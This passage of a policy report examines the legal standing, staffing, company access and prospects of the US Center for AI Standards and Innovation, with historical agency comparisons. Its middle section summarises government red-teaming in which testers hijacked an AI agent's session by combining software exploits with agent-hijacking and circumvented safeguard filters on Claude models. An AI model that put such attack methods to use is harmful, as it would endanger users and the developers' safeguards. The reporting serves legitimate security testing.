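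Congress requires NIST to work on AI standards but only permits it to study whether AI systems are safe. An administration could therefore close the center and stop all testing of frontier models without breaking any law. Congress never authorised the institute itself, as Paul Winfree complained in 2024, but the same legislation did authorise much of the institute's research.

The power to sign agreements with companies is older still, and NIST would keep it if the center closed. The Stevenson-Wydler Act, as Congress amended it in 1986, lets federal laboratories enter cooperative research agreements with private firms. A laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, and it can keep some of the results confidential for up to five years. The existing agreements are less secure, because NIST announced them as agreements with the institute or the center. A company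 that wanted to leave could treat the closure as the end of its agreement, though it could withdraw anyway because the agreements are voluntary.

NIST would also keep its other AI office, the Information Technology Laboratory, which wrote NIST's framework for AI risk. NIST's March 2026 presentation divided the agency's AI programs between the laboratory and the center. The House spending report assigns several AI tasks to NIST as a whole, including guidance on the security of open-source models. In principle, the laboratory could take over the center's evaluations the day after the center was abolished.

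| What the center has | Where it comes from | If a commerce secretary closed the center |
|---|---|---|
| Name and mandate | Lutnick's 2025 statement, as amended | Both end, and a later secretary could restore them |
| Role as industry's main contact in government | The same statement | Ends unless the secretary reassigns it |
| Budget line | Yearly spending directions | Lapses, but NIST keeps its wider AI budget |
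| Agreements already signed with companies | Negotiation | Uncertain |
| Power to sign such agreements | Stevenson-Wydler Act | NIST keeps it |
| Permission to research AI safety | National AI Initiative Act | NIST keeps it |
| Power to compel companies | None | Nothing to lose |

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also has no statute of its own, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament. It still has more influence than the American institute, so their legal footing cannot explain the difference.

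So abolishing a body without its own statute destroys little legal authority if the executive closes it. Congress could do more damage by closing the center through a spending law that also forbids NIST to spend money on similar work. NIST would still have permission to study AI safety, but couldn't use it while the ban lasted. Anyone who wants to close the center to build something better should care a great deal about who closes it and with what wording.

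This finding also removes one reason for keeping the center. Commerce announced the original institute within two days of Biden's order, and a future secretary could recreate its legal form just as fast. If abolishing the center would set scrutiny back by years, the delay must come from losing staff, access to companies or political support.

### What codification would add

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the center authority of its own. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 a week later, after adopting a substitute text that it said made technical changes.

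As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the commerce secretary to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Its director would have to evaluate frontier models from the United States and foreign adversaries, and create a process for voluntary testing agreements. The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules on pay. Companies could refuse to cooperate, since the bill gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power.

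Two of its provisions address what went wrong in 2026. The White House would have to include the director in any AI policy process it convened, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The center had no such right to cite when officials told its staff in May not to meet other agencies. The director could also publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This protection is weaker because the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and someone who had watched Collin Burns lose the job after four days might rarely choose to publish.

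The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress set aside for the center in 2026, but the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported his explanation that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said the right figure might be even higher but he did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer's explanation was a House rule that kept such bills under the $20 million ceiling. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on expert staff. The committee unanimously supported having the center but put off deciding how large it should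 be.

The bill as introduced also would not move the center out of NIST. Under its text, the Commerce secretary "may" study whether the center should join another Commerce agency or become one itself, and whether it needs more authority and money. A secretary who preferred a weak center could choose not to do the study. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving the center out of Commerce, to the Energy, State or War departments, because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with safety. The study would not cover those options.

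Codifying a converted body can also set its new purpose in law. In September 2024 the same committee approved a bill to codify the original institute. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* gives the bill's stated purpose as American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 bill's purpose clause is nearly the same but omits those words, and "safety" appears nowhere in the bill as introduced. Today an official who wanted to restore the original mission would only have to replace a statement by Lutnick, but if the bill became law, that official would be working against a choice Congress had made.

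But the bill would codify a milder conversion than the one Lutnick carried out. It leaves out the duty to resist foreign regulation, the task most likely to conflict with honest testing. It also requires work on AI robustness and interpretability (how well people can understand a model's inner workings), and in committee Democrats added standards for AI agents and assessments of AI systems that do AI research by themselves. People worried about loss of control would want all of these. The director could take "any other action" necessary for the center's broad purposes, which include measuring risks, so a sympathetic director could probably resume most of the old institute's work without a new law.

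The clause on company information is more worrying because it would bar federal, state and local governments from using what a company gives the center to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would share more with this assurance, but if a developer told the center that its model could help make a pathogen, a regulator might be unable to act on that disclosure. The clause leaves unclear whether the center's own test results count as information from the company. No statute now imposes such a limit on the center specifically, so codification could make its findings less useful to anyone with the power to act on them.

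The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the bills had reached the House floor, and there was no sign of a vote by early December. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The broader FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills, which would create a regulator, are not law either. Even if the bill passed, it would expire after five years, and before then a future Congress could leave the center in law but not fund it.

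### A statute without money

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 without repealing the 1972 act that created it. OTA advised members of Congress on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw the office and could issue subpoenas. By 1995 OTA had about 140 full-time staff and a yearly budget of about $22 million, and it had produced some 750 reports. It was larger than the US center is now and had a far stronger legal basis. But the new Republican majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and it gave OTA only enough money to close down, which it did that September.

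The act made revival procedurally easy. House rules generally bar spending on purposes that no law authorises. Because OTA's act still authorised the office, supporters could repeatedly seek money for it by amending ordinary spending bills. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, asked for $2.5 million in 2014 and lost by 248 votes to 164. Representative Mark Takano asked for the same amount in 2018 and lost by 217 to 195. Each request was about a ninth of OTA's last budget, even before adjusting for inflation. After Democrats won the House that autumn, its Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to reopen the office, but the final spending law left the money out.

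Some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO ran a trial technology assessment in 2002 and later began doing such studies regularly. In January 2019 it created a science and technology team, which grew to more than 100 people within a few years. Later that year the National Academy of Public Administration, in a study that Congress had requested, recommended strengthening existing bodies instead of reopening OTA.

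OTA's statute preserved its name, its formal powers and an easy way to ask for money, but its experts found other jobs and members of Congress learned to work without it. The comparison with AI testing is imperfect because general advice on science rarely feels urgent, whereas a government frightened by a new model might find money much faster. A dormant statute could then save months of legislating. But the US center could be recreated without legislation, so an unfunded statute would add little beyond rights such as a seat in White House discussions, which a center without staff could not use.

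GAO's growth gives more support to the view that another agency would pick up the work if the center closed. GAO already had money, staff and the trust of Congress, and it eventually took on much of the work OTA had done. But it took seven years to try a single assessment and more than 23 to create a dedicated team. NIST would also have the legal power to resume testing immediately, but it could take just as long to do so.

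## Do expert staff and access to AI companies survive conversion?

Access to AI companies survived the American conversion and later expanded. The institute had testing agreements with two companies when President Trump took office, and the center had agreements with five by May 2026. Staff retention was weaker. A team of about 30 was still testing unreleased models in 2026, but the first director had left before the conversion, and the center's best-known scientist moved to an advisory role about a year after the conversion. Replacing what remained would probably take at least a year, judging by how long both institutes took to publish their first results.

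### The agreements with companies

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, promising the institute access to major new models before and after release and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Both agreements outlasted the conversion in altered form. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). The statement does not specify whether the two companies now owe the center more access or less.

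NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover research and testing before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may also hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. These versions matter because an ordinary model usually refuses to discuss, say, how to make a pathogen more infectious. If testers get only refusals, they learn that the safeguards worked that day, but not how much the model knows or what would happen if somebody removed the safeguards.

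There is no sign that any of the companies withdrew after the announcement disappeared from the center's website, but the center probably lost some leverage over them. A company that quietly stops cooperating has less to fear if the public can't easily look up what it promised.

The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements, which is a respectable rate for so small an office. It had published roughly five of them, counting the two joint tests of 2024 and three studies of Chinese models, so outsiders can't check the quality of the other 35 or so. They also can't tell from the total how long each test lasted, or whether the company got the results early enough to change anything.

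A larger agency with a stronger legal basis would not automatically get the same access. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. It lacked access even though it has a basis in statute and is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, and the model was especially good at hacking. Another department that took over the center's work would probably have to negotiate with each company first.

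### What the access produced

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the two institutes had found in their products. OpenAI's post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, contains the best evidence that the converted American center could still do valuable work. The center had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user, and continued testing it after its launch in July. The staff found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites.

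The center's engineers had at first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked an attack. They got past those protections by combining ordinary software hacking with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Few government offices anywhere employ people skilled in both kinds of attack, and the center still had these people weeks after Commerce rewrote its mandate.

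The British institute focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave the testers versions of the models that would not refuse requests and let them read the internal reasoning of the systems that monitor users' conversations.

Anthropic's post, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, describes similar work on the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. Both institutes found ways around successive versions of the filters. One weakness was so general that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of patching it. The company had given the institutes several configurations, some without protection, along with internal documents and the filters' scores for each attempted attack. Anthropic concluded that testers find more when they know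 the system well and work on it for months, which a one-off test shortly before release does not allow.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and reporting that they immediately fixed flaws found by government experts makes them look responsible. Neither post lists problems that remained unsolved. But the details are specific, and both governments' testers could have contradicted them.

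By July 2026 the American center appeared less often in such accounts. Transformer examined two release documents, and both credited UK AISI but did not mention the American center. The center may have become less capable, or companies may no longer have given it enough time. There are also more innocent explanations. If the center mostly measures what a model can do once its safeguards are off, it will find few holes in those safeguards. Companies may leave out findings that bear on national security. Release documents are also an incomplete record of who found what, since OpenAI described the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a post two months after the launch.

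The comparison suggests a decline, but two documents cannot establish one. The contrast with September 2025 is still worrying, because a year earlier both companies had praised the center by name.

Scale AI works with the center under a cooperative research agreement rather than a testing memorandum, and this arrangement has produced public results. Together they developed the DualChem chemistry benchmark. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need their own unpublished tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. An evaluation office that stopped writing new questions would therefore lose its usefulness even if companies kept sending it models.

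### Who left

The center's staff numbers do not show how many of its people worked for the original institute, and an office can keep its headcount while losing its most experienced people. The publicly known departures were at the top. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration, four months before the conversion, and later joined Anthropic. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of Kelly and other former Biden officials may have soured its relations with Trump's advisers. If so, Kelly's move hurt the office somewhat, since officials later removed Collin Burns partly over ties to Anthropic.

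Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models from human feedback, joined the institute in April 2024 as head of AI safety. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, the job was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that raise national security concerns. Christiano stayed through the change of president and the conversion, which is some evidence that conversion preserves expertise.

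Christiano moved away from the center in stages, though by August 2026 people who follow it were describing Christiano as gone. MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a profile at a training program for AI safety researchers, already listed Christiano as a technical advisor in early June. In July Christiano was both an advisor to the center and executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had founded before entering government. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board. The foundation still described Christiano as a senior advisor at the center, but said Christiano would take no part in OpenAI matters or in any model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described the government role in the past tense, as did the introduction to a November interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

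For at least part of 2026, the center had Christiano's name and advice, but Christiano was no longer doing the job it had hired him for. Even Transformer, a well-informed publication, missed the change. When it praised the center's technical talent in July, it gave Christiano as its example and used his old title.

Christiano gave research as the reason for leaving. ARC is trying to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, well enough to predict when they will become dangerous, and Christiano thought other safety researchers undervalued this work. Christiano planned to keep advising governments part of the time and did not publicly blame the administration. The dates only partly fit a political explanation. The change of title came after the White House had removed Burns and told the staff to avoid other agencies, but before newspapers reported the order to stop publishing.

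The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left at about the same time, which is a reason not to read too much into Christiano's move. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was returning to California for family reasons, and that he would start an alignment research nonprofit there and continue to advise the institute. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the institute's strategy, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation in October. The institute has plenty of money, freedom to publish and the prime minister's attention, yet it also loses senior people after two or three years.

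The British institute can replace expert staff more easily than its American counterpart. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* says the British institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds during Goebelbecker's two years there, which suggests that the usual estimate of its size, three times the American headcount, is low. Irving wrote of a "deep bench" and used the same post to recruit a successor. At an office of 30, one person may be the only expert on a subject.

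### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could credibly leave, but those who have left can no longer complain from inside. Hirschman also argued that the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, and these are often the people who would have complained most effectively.

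AI testers find it unusually easy to leave for other jobs. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what private companies pay even average AI specialists. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for a typical technical employee, or about $350,000 with overheads, and thought senior researchers would need more than the normal federal maximum. At $350,000 each, 30 people would cost $10.5 million a year, slightly more than Congress set aside for the center in 2026. The center therefore couldn't afford to match outside offers to keep staff, even if the law allowed it.

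It has to rely on loyalty and voice instead. Irving joined the British institute and enjoyed working there for reasons that had little to do with pay. He valued colleagues who took AI seriously, access to senior decision-makers and research that quickly affected policy. In his first few days, the government asked him to check the technical wording of commitments that AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul. He also found that successful work earned the institute more freedom from civil service procedures, which made it a better place to work.

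The White House took away much of this in 2026. Staff who are not allowed to publish or meet other agencies have little voice outside their own office, and their threat to resign has little force if the officials above them do not value the work. On Hirschman's account, this should drive out the best people first. But the center still found recruits. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited outside experts to apply for federal jobs or to come as guest researchers, and the White House requested $27 million for the center in its fiscal 2027 budget.

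Hirschman also explained why some people stay longer than they should. Unlike a customer who stops buying from a shop, an official who resigns still has to live with the government's policies. The worse those policies become, the more important it may seem to stay and limit the damage. His example was American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their superiors grew used to their objections, and having a known dissenter in the room let everyone feel that they had heard the other side. People who expect AI to be catastrophic have an even stronger reason to stay, so their staying does not prove that the center is working well.

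In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis followed the careers of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They found that presidential elections made senior career officials more likely to leave, especially at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's.

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found no political cycle in departures across the civil service as a whole, so most employees stay whoever is president. They also compared the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the other one. Contracts ran over budget more when the officer and the president were from different parties, by about 8% of the average overrun. They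 attribute this to lower morale.

The two findings are compatible, since senior officials are a small part of the workforce. They suggest that after a change of president or mandate, the center would lose some leaders and a little effort, but most of its staff would stay. Both studies probably understate the risk of exit, because few of the employees they cover could multiply their pay by changing jobs. They may overstate the loss of effort, because a tester who disagrees with the president about nearly everything can still enjoy breaking into a Chinese model.

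### How long rebuilding takes

Abolition would end all these jobs at once. The time it took to set up the two institutes gives a rough idea of how long a government would need to recreate them. For Britain, that time should be counted from April 2023, when the government announced the taskforce that became UK AISI.

| Milestone | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | November 2023 | April 2023 |
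| First leader named | February 2024 (3 months) | June 2023 (2 months) |
| First promises of access from companies | August 2024 (10 months) | June 2023 (2 months) |
| First published test results | November 2024 (12 months) | May 2024 (13 months) |
| First published joint test of a named model | November 2024 (12 months) | November 2024 (19 months) |

Britain started with £100 million and the prime minister's personal backing, and the Americans with very little money, but both took about a year to publish their first results. The extra money seems to have made Britain's effort larger but not faster. Promises of access did not bring quick results either. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain early access in June 2023, but the first results came 11 months later and covered five models that the institute did not name. The joint test in the table covered an upgraded version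 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hiring accounts for part of the delay. Irving agreed to join in December 2023 and started in April 2024, although he chose to spend some of that time travelling. The America First Policy Institute complains that federal hiring is slow and bureaucratic, and a new office would have to go through that process for every employee.

A second attempt could go faster, because the methods and much of the software now exist, companies have signed such agreements before, and far more people have experience testing models than in 2023. It could also go more slowly, because the first attempts had the support of a president and a prime minister, and the companies were eager to look cooperative. About six to 18 months from the decision to rebuild to the first useful results seems a reasonable guess, plus the time it takes to reach that decision.

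Rebuilding a full team would take longer. When the Agriculture Department moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City in 2019, most of the affected employees chose not to move. The Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that staff numbers and output had largely recovered within about two years, but that most employees were new and less experienced. Those agencies kept their budgets, names and legal duties throughout, whereas an abolished AI center would have none of these to help it recruit.

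A gap of a year or two matters more if AI is advancing quickly. Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Anyone who finds that plausible has strong reason not to close even a small working team. Someone who expects decades of gradual progress could more easily accept a gap in exchange for a better agency.

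### Experts without the office

The strongest reason to doubt this estimate is that staff would keep their expertise if the office closed. They would move to companies, universities and nonprofits, and many would go on testing models there. Irving came to government believing that most important safety research had to happen inside AI companies, but decided after two years that this had been a "bad take". He now thinks some of the British institute's work is good because the institute is part of the government, and some because it is an independent organisation full of talented people. The second kind of work could move to a nonprofit without losing much.

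If the body were abolished, companies could still send their models to private testers, which they already use, and to UK AISI, which examines American models before release. Fenkell said that Scale could repeat its chemistry benchmark in any field the government cares about, though he thought the government itself would have to interpret the results and set policy. A future president could rehire some of the same people and start from the old agreements.

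But the new jobs can make it harder for former staff to return to government. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argued that outsiders should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Christiano had helped to do that for several companies as a government scientist, but had to give up evaluating all of them to become a director of OpenAI. The knowledge Christiano gained in government now mainly helps that company. Burns had the opposite problem, since the White House objected to the industry experience that made him a strong candidate. A rebuilt office would want people who understand the leading companies from the inside, but each year that former testers spend at those companies gives them more financial and political ties to explain.

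Some of the work also cannot be done outside government, even by the same experts. A nonprofit cannot freely use classified knowledge about nuclear or biological weapons, and IFP expects tests in these fields to need partners such as the Energy Department. Former officials also cannot sit in on the meetings where a government decides what to do about a model. But the center's own staff were excluded from such meetings for part of 2026, so closing the center that summer would have reduced scrutiny less than closing it a year earlier.

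## Do weakened public bodies get their purpose back?

Some weakened American agencies have recovered their purpose, taking from about three years to more than 20. Recovery was quicker where an agency still had statutory powers that a new head could start using again. It was slowest where the work depended on annual funding from Congress, as the US center's does. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington in April 2026, they decided they wanted frontier models tested after all, but they gave much of the new work to agencies other than the center.

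### The Environmental Protection Agency

Anne Gorsuch, a lawyer and former Colorado legislator, took over the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May 1981 under President Reagan, who wanted it smaller. In 22 months she cut its operating budget by roughly a fifth. Its staff fell from about 13,100 in fiscal 1980 to 10,800 in fiscal 1983. She also broke up the enforcement office, and the civil cases the agency sent to the Justice Department fell from 210 in fiscal 1980 to 112 in fiscal 1982.

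EPA was hollowed out but not converted, because Congress had not changed its purpose. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act still set out EPA's duties, and both let private citizens sue if it failed to perform them. More than four fifths of the staff remained, and some passed information to congressional investigators.

Those investigators started the recovery. In 1982 House committees were investigating claims that officials had manipulated Superfund, the toxic waste cleanup program, for political ends. Gorsuch withheld documents on Reagan's orders, and the House cited her for contempt that December. She resigned in March 1983. Reagan faced an election the following year and needed the scandal to end, so he brought back William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first administrator. The Senate confirmed him unanimously.

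EPA sent 251 civil cases to the Justice Department in fiscal 1984, more than before the cuts, though staff numbers did not pass their 1980 level until fiscal 1987. Congress no longer trusted the agency to act unless forced to, so in 1984 it rewrote the hazardous waste law with dozens of deadlines. If EPA missed some of them, the law itself would ban companies from disposing of certain wastes on land, so industry also had a reason to want the rules written on time. EPA ended up with stricter legal duties than it had before Gorsuch arrived.

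Four decades later, another administration reversed much of the recovery. In July 2025, EPA announced that it would close its research office and shrink from 16,155 employees that January to 12,448, fewer than it had in 1980.

### Gun research at the injury center

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the National Center for Injury Prevention and Control in 1992. Like the US AI center, it is a scientific office inside a larger agency and has no regulatory power. CDC's injury program had funded research on guns, including a 1993 study that linked keeping a gun at home to nearly three times the risk of a homicide there. The National Rifle Association (NRA) lobbied Congress to close the whole center.

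Congress settled on a smaller punishment in 1996. It redirected $2.6 million of the center's budget, the amount the center had spent on gun research the year before, to work on brain injuries. A clause named after Representative Jay Dickey also barred the center from using its funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The clause did not prohibit research, but CDC officials could not be sure which findings Congress would treat as advocacy, and they almost stopped funding gun research. The New York Times reported in 2011 that CDC was giving the NRA advance notice of gun studies by researchers CDC funded.

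The injury center itself prospered, with work on falls, brain injuries and later opioid overdoses. In 2002 it started a national database of violent deaths, which included deaths from guns and covered all 50 states by 2018. Researchers had better data when the money returned than when it stopped, but the field was short of people. Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician who kept studying guns throughout, estimated in 2013 that the country had only about a dozen experienced gun researchers.

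Public outrage alone did not bring the money back. After a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, President Obama ordered CDC to resume gun violence research and asked Congress for $10 million. Congress refused. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Congress stated that the Dickey clause allowed the research but still provided no money for it. Democrats won the House that November, and the spending law for fiscal 2020 ended the 23-year lapse with $25 million, split between CDC and the National Institutes of Health.

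This revival has also proved fragile. In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off most of the staff in the center's violence prevention division, and its budget for fiscal 2026 proposed closing the center. Congress kept the center in the spending law it passed in early 2026, but the funding does not bring back the specialists who have left.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, it gave the bureau unusual protection. The bureau can write rules and sue lenders. Its director draws money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit, so the bureau does not depend on yearly spending bills.

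None of this helped much against a hostile director. Mick Mulvaney, who had once called the bureau a "sick, sad" joke, became its acting head in November 2017. For one quarter he asked the Federal Reserve for no money and ran the bureau on its reserves. He also took enforcement powers away from the office that handled lending discrimination. Public enforcement actions fell from about 55 in 2015 to 11 in 2018.

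The number of cases rose again to 48 in 2020 under Kathy Kraninger, another Trump appointee, although many were small. Kraninger resigned at President Biden's request on his inauguration day in January 2021, and her temporary replacement began reversing her policies within weeks. Under Biden the bureau brought fewer cases a year than in 2020, but some were much larger, including one that Wells Fargo settled for $3.7 billion in 2022. An agency's case count can therefore recover before its purpose does, and the number of evaluations a revived AI testing office runs could be misleading in the same way.

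Biden could replace Kraninger immediately because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Seila Law* (2020) that the president may dismiss the bureau's director at will. Opponents of the bureau had fought for that ruling, which also let President Trump dismiss Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025. The new acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all work and closed the headquarters, and the bureau later dropped more than 20 enforcement cases.

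In April 2025 the bureau's leaders tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. A federal judge stopped them, because the executive may not shut down a body that Congress has required by law. That July, Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half. When the full federal appeals court in Washington heard the case in February 2026, the bureau still had more than a thousand employees, but they were doing little of its former work.

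A statute therefore kept the bureau open but did not keep it useful. The US center lacks even that protection, because no law requires it to exist and a judge would have no comparable ground for keeping it open.

### What the recoveries depended on

| Body | What was cut | What survived | What set off recovery | Time from cuts to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, from 1981 | A fifth of the operating budget, a sixth of the staff and nearly half of civil referrals | Environmental statutes, most staff and citizens' right to sue | The Superfund scandal | Three years for enforcement, six for staff |
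| CDC's injury center, from 1996 | $2.6 million a year for gun research | The center, its other research and its data collection | Parkland and a new House majority | 23 years |
| CFPB, from 2017 | Four fifths of enforcement actions, compared with 2015 | Legal powers, Federal Reserve funding and most staff | A new president | About three years |

In every case, recovery began outside the agency, when a scandal or an election put somebody else in charge of it or its money. What remained of the agency then determined how much that person could do and how fast. Ruckelshaus and Biden's appointees could use legal powers their agencies still had. Obama could only give the CDC an order, because the money had to come from a Congress that opposed the work.

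The US center would probably recover in two stages. A sympathetic commerce secretary could rewrite its mandate and let it publish again within days, much as Biden's appointees changed course at the CFPB. A larger budget and any power over companies would require Congress, as with gun research. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. A similar change helped the injury center, but gun researchers still waited almost a year for the spending law after the House changed hands in January 2019.

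Conversion also makes a body's original purpose harder to restore. The EPA and the CFPB kept their original purposes in statute throughout, so their new leaders could tell staff and courts that they were returning to the purposes set by law. But the US center's purpose changed with Lutnick's statement in June 2025. Anyone who restores the earlier purpose will be deciding anew what the center is for, and supporters of its work on Chinese models or American standards may resist.

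Even the faster recoveries look slow compared with the pace of AI. Three years from the center's conversion would be June 2028. Most of that time would be spent waiting for political change, and preserving expertise would not shorten the wait.

These three examples cannot show how often weakened bodies recover. They are famous partly because people fought over them and partly because they came back. If a small office lost most of its staff in 1985 and never recovered, few historians would have written about it. The Office of Technology Assessment is a rare well-known case of a body that did not recover. Its statute is still in place, but it has had no funding since 1995.

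A fair test would follow every federal body that lost, say, a fifth of its staff in a given decade, along with those that governments closed outright, for 20 years. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much the surviving body contributed to a recovery. The anger that restored EPA in 1983 might have produced a new environmental agency if Reagan had abolished the old one. The cases support the narrower conclusion that recovery is possible and that powers already in law make it faster.

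### What the center gained from the Mythos scare

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because it could break into computer systems, and within weeks the administration wanted models tested. Some people had argued for keeping the center because a government might want it later. They had an example much sooner than the histories of older agencies would suggest.

Having the center already in place did save time. It announced agreements with three more companies about a month after the alarm began, while the original institute took ten months to sign its first two. During the dispute over export controls, Chris Fall, who then led the center, received briefings on what Anthropic's model could do and held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. According to Transformer, the center was also going to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary model standards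 the White House was developing.

Most of the new responsibility went to other bodies. Trump's executive order of 2 June assigned classified benchmarking of AI models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan said the order asks developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review.

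Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that CISA also got the job of issuing binding directives on how federal agencies defend their networks. These could help agencies obtain security tools, possibly including frontier models. The order also set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity that companies could choose to join. CISA received its new tasks only weeks after it was unable to get access to Mythos, while the center already had working relations with the company that made Mythos.

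Some of this division is sensible. The NSA employs many skilled hackers with security clearances, and the Treasury is responsible for the security of banks, which are obvious targets. But conversion may have limited the work the center could be given. Lutnick's 2025 mandate gave the center the lead on *unclassified* evaluations, so when the White House decided that the important tests should be secret, that gave it a ready reason to assign them elsewhere, though the NSA would have been a strong candidate under any mandate.

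If the aim is effective scrutiny, it does not matter which agency runs the test. A competent NSA evaluation that reaches the president is better than a competent evaluation by the center that nobody reads. The order suggests that the government could have found testers for cyber risks without the center, which is some evidence against the center's importance. This is less reassuring for other dangers, because the tasks Roll Call described all concern computer security, and agencies that mainly defend networks have little reason to study whether a model deceives its developers.

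The center played a marginal role in the export controls on Mythos and Fable. Politico listed seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, according to Transformer. The list included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, but nobody from the center. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. The center was similarly marginal when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

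Extra money would not have changed this, since the center had apparently tested the technology in time. The people making the decision didn't depend on its findings. In 1983, by contrast, Ruckelshaus needed EPA's staff to bring cases against polluters.

By December the administration had gone well beyond voluntary reviews. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under a proposed licensing system, companies would need approval to release a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford described this system as in effect a formal version of what the administration was already doing. If that is right, the federal government now has more control over model releases than it ever had under Biden, and the center has played only a small part in that change.

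Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had suggested to Transformer in July that a frightening event might create sudden interest in "beefing up CAISI". Mythos was such an event, but within the executive branch it mainly benefited agencies that were already powerful. Congress has been more willing to consider building on CAISI, although its members disagree about whether to do so.

### Which body the bills would use

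Mythos also helped start the legislation. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the model's hacking abilities had motivated her to support such a bill. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, gave the center a prominent place. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office names it in the heading of the first subtitle. The center would have left NIST and licensed the private organisations that audit AI developers.

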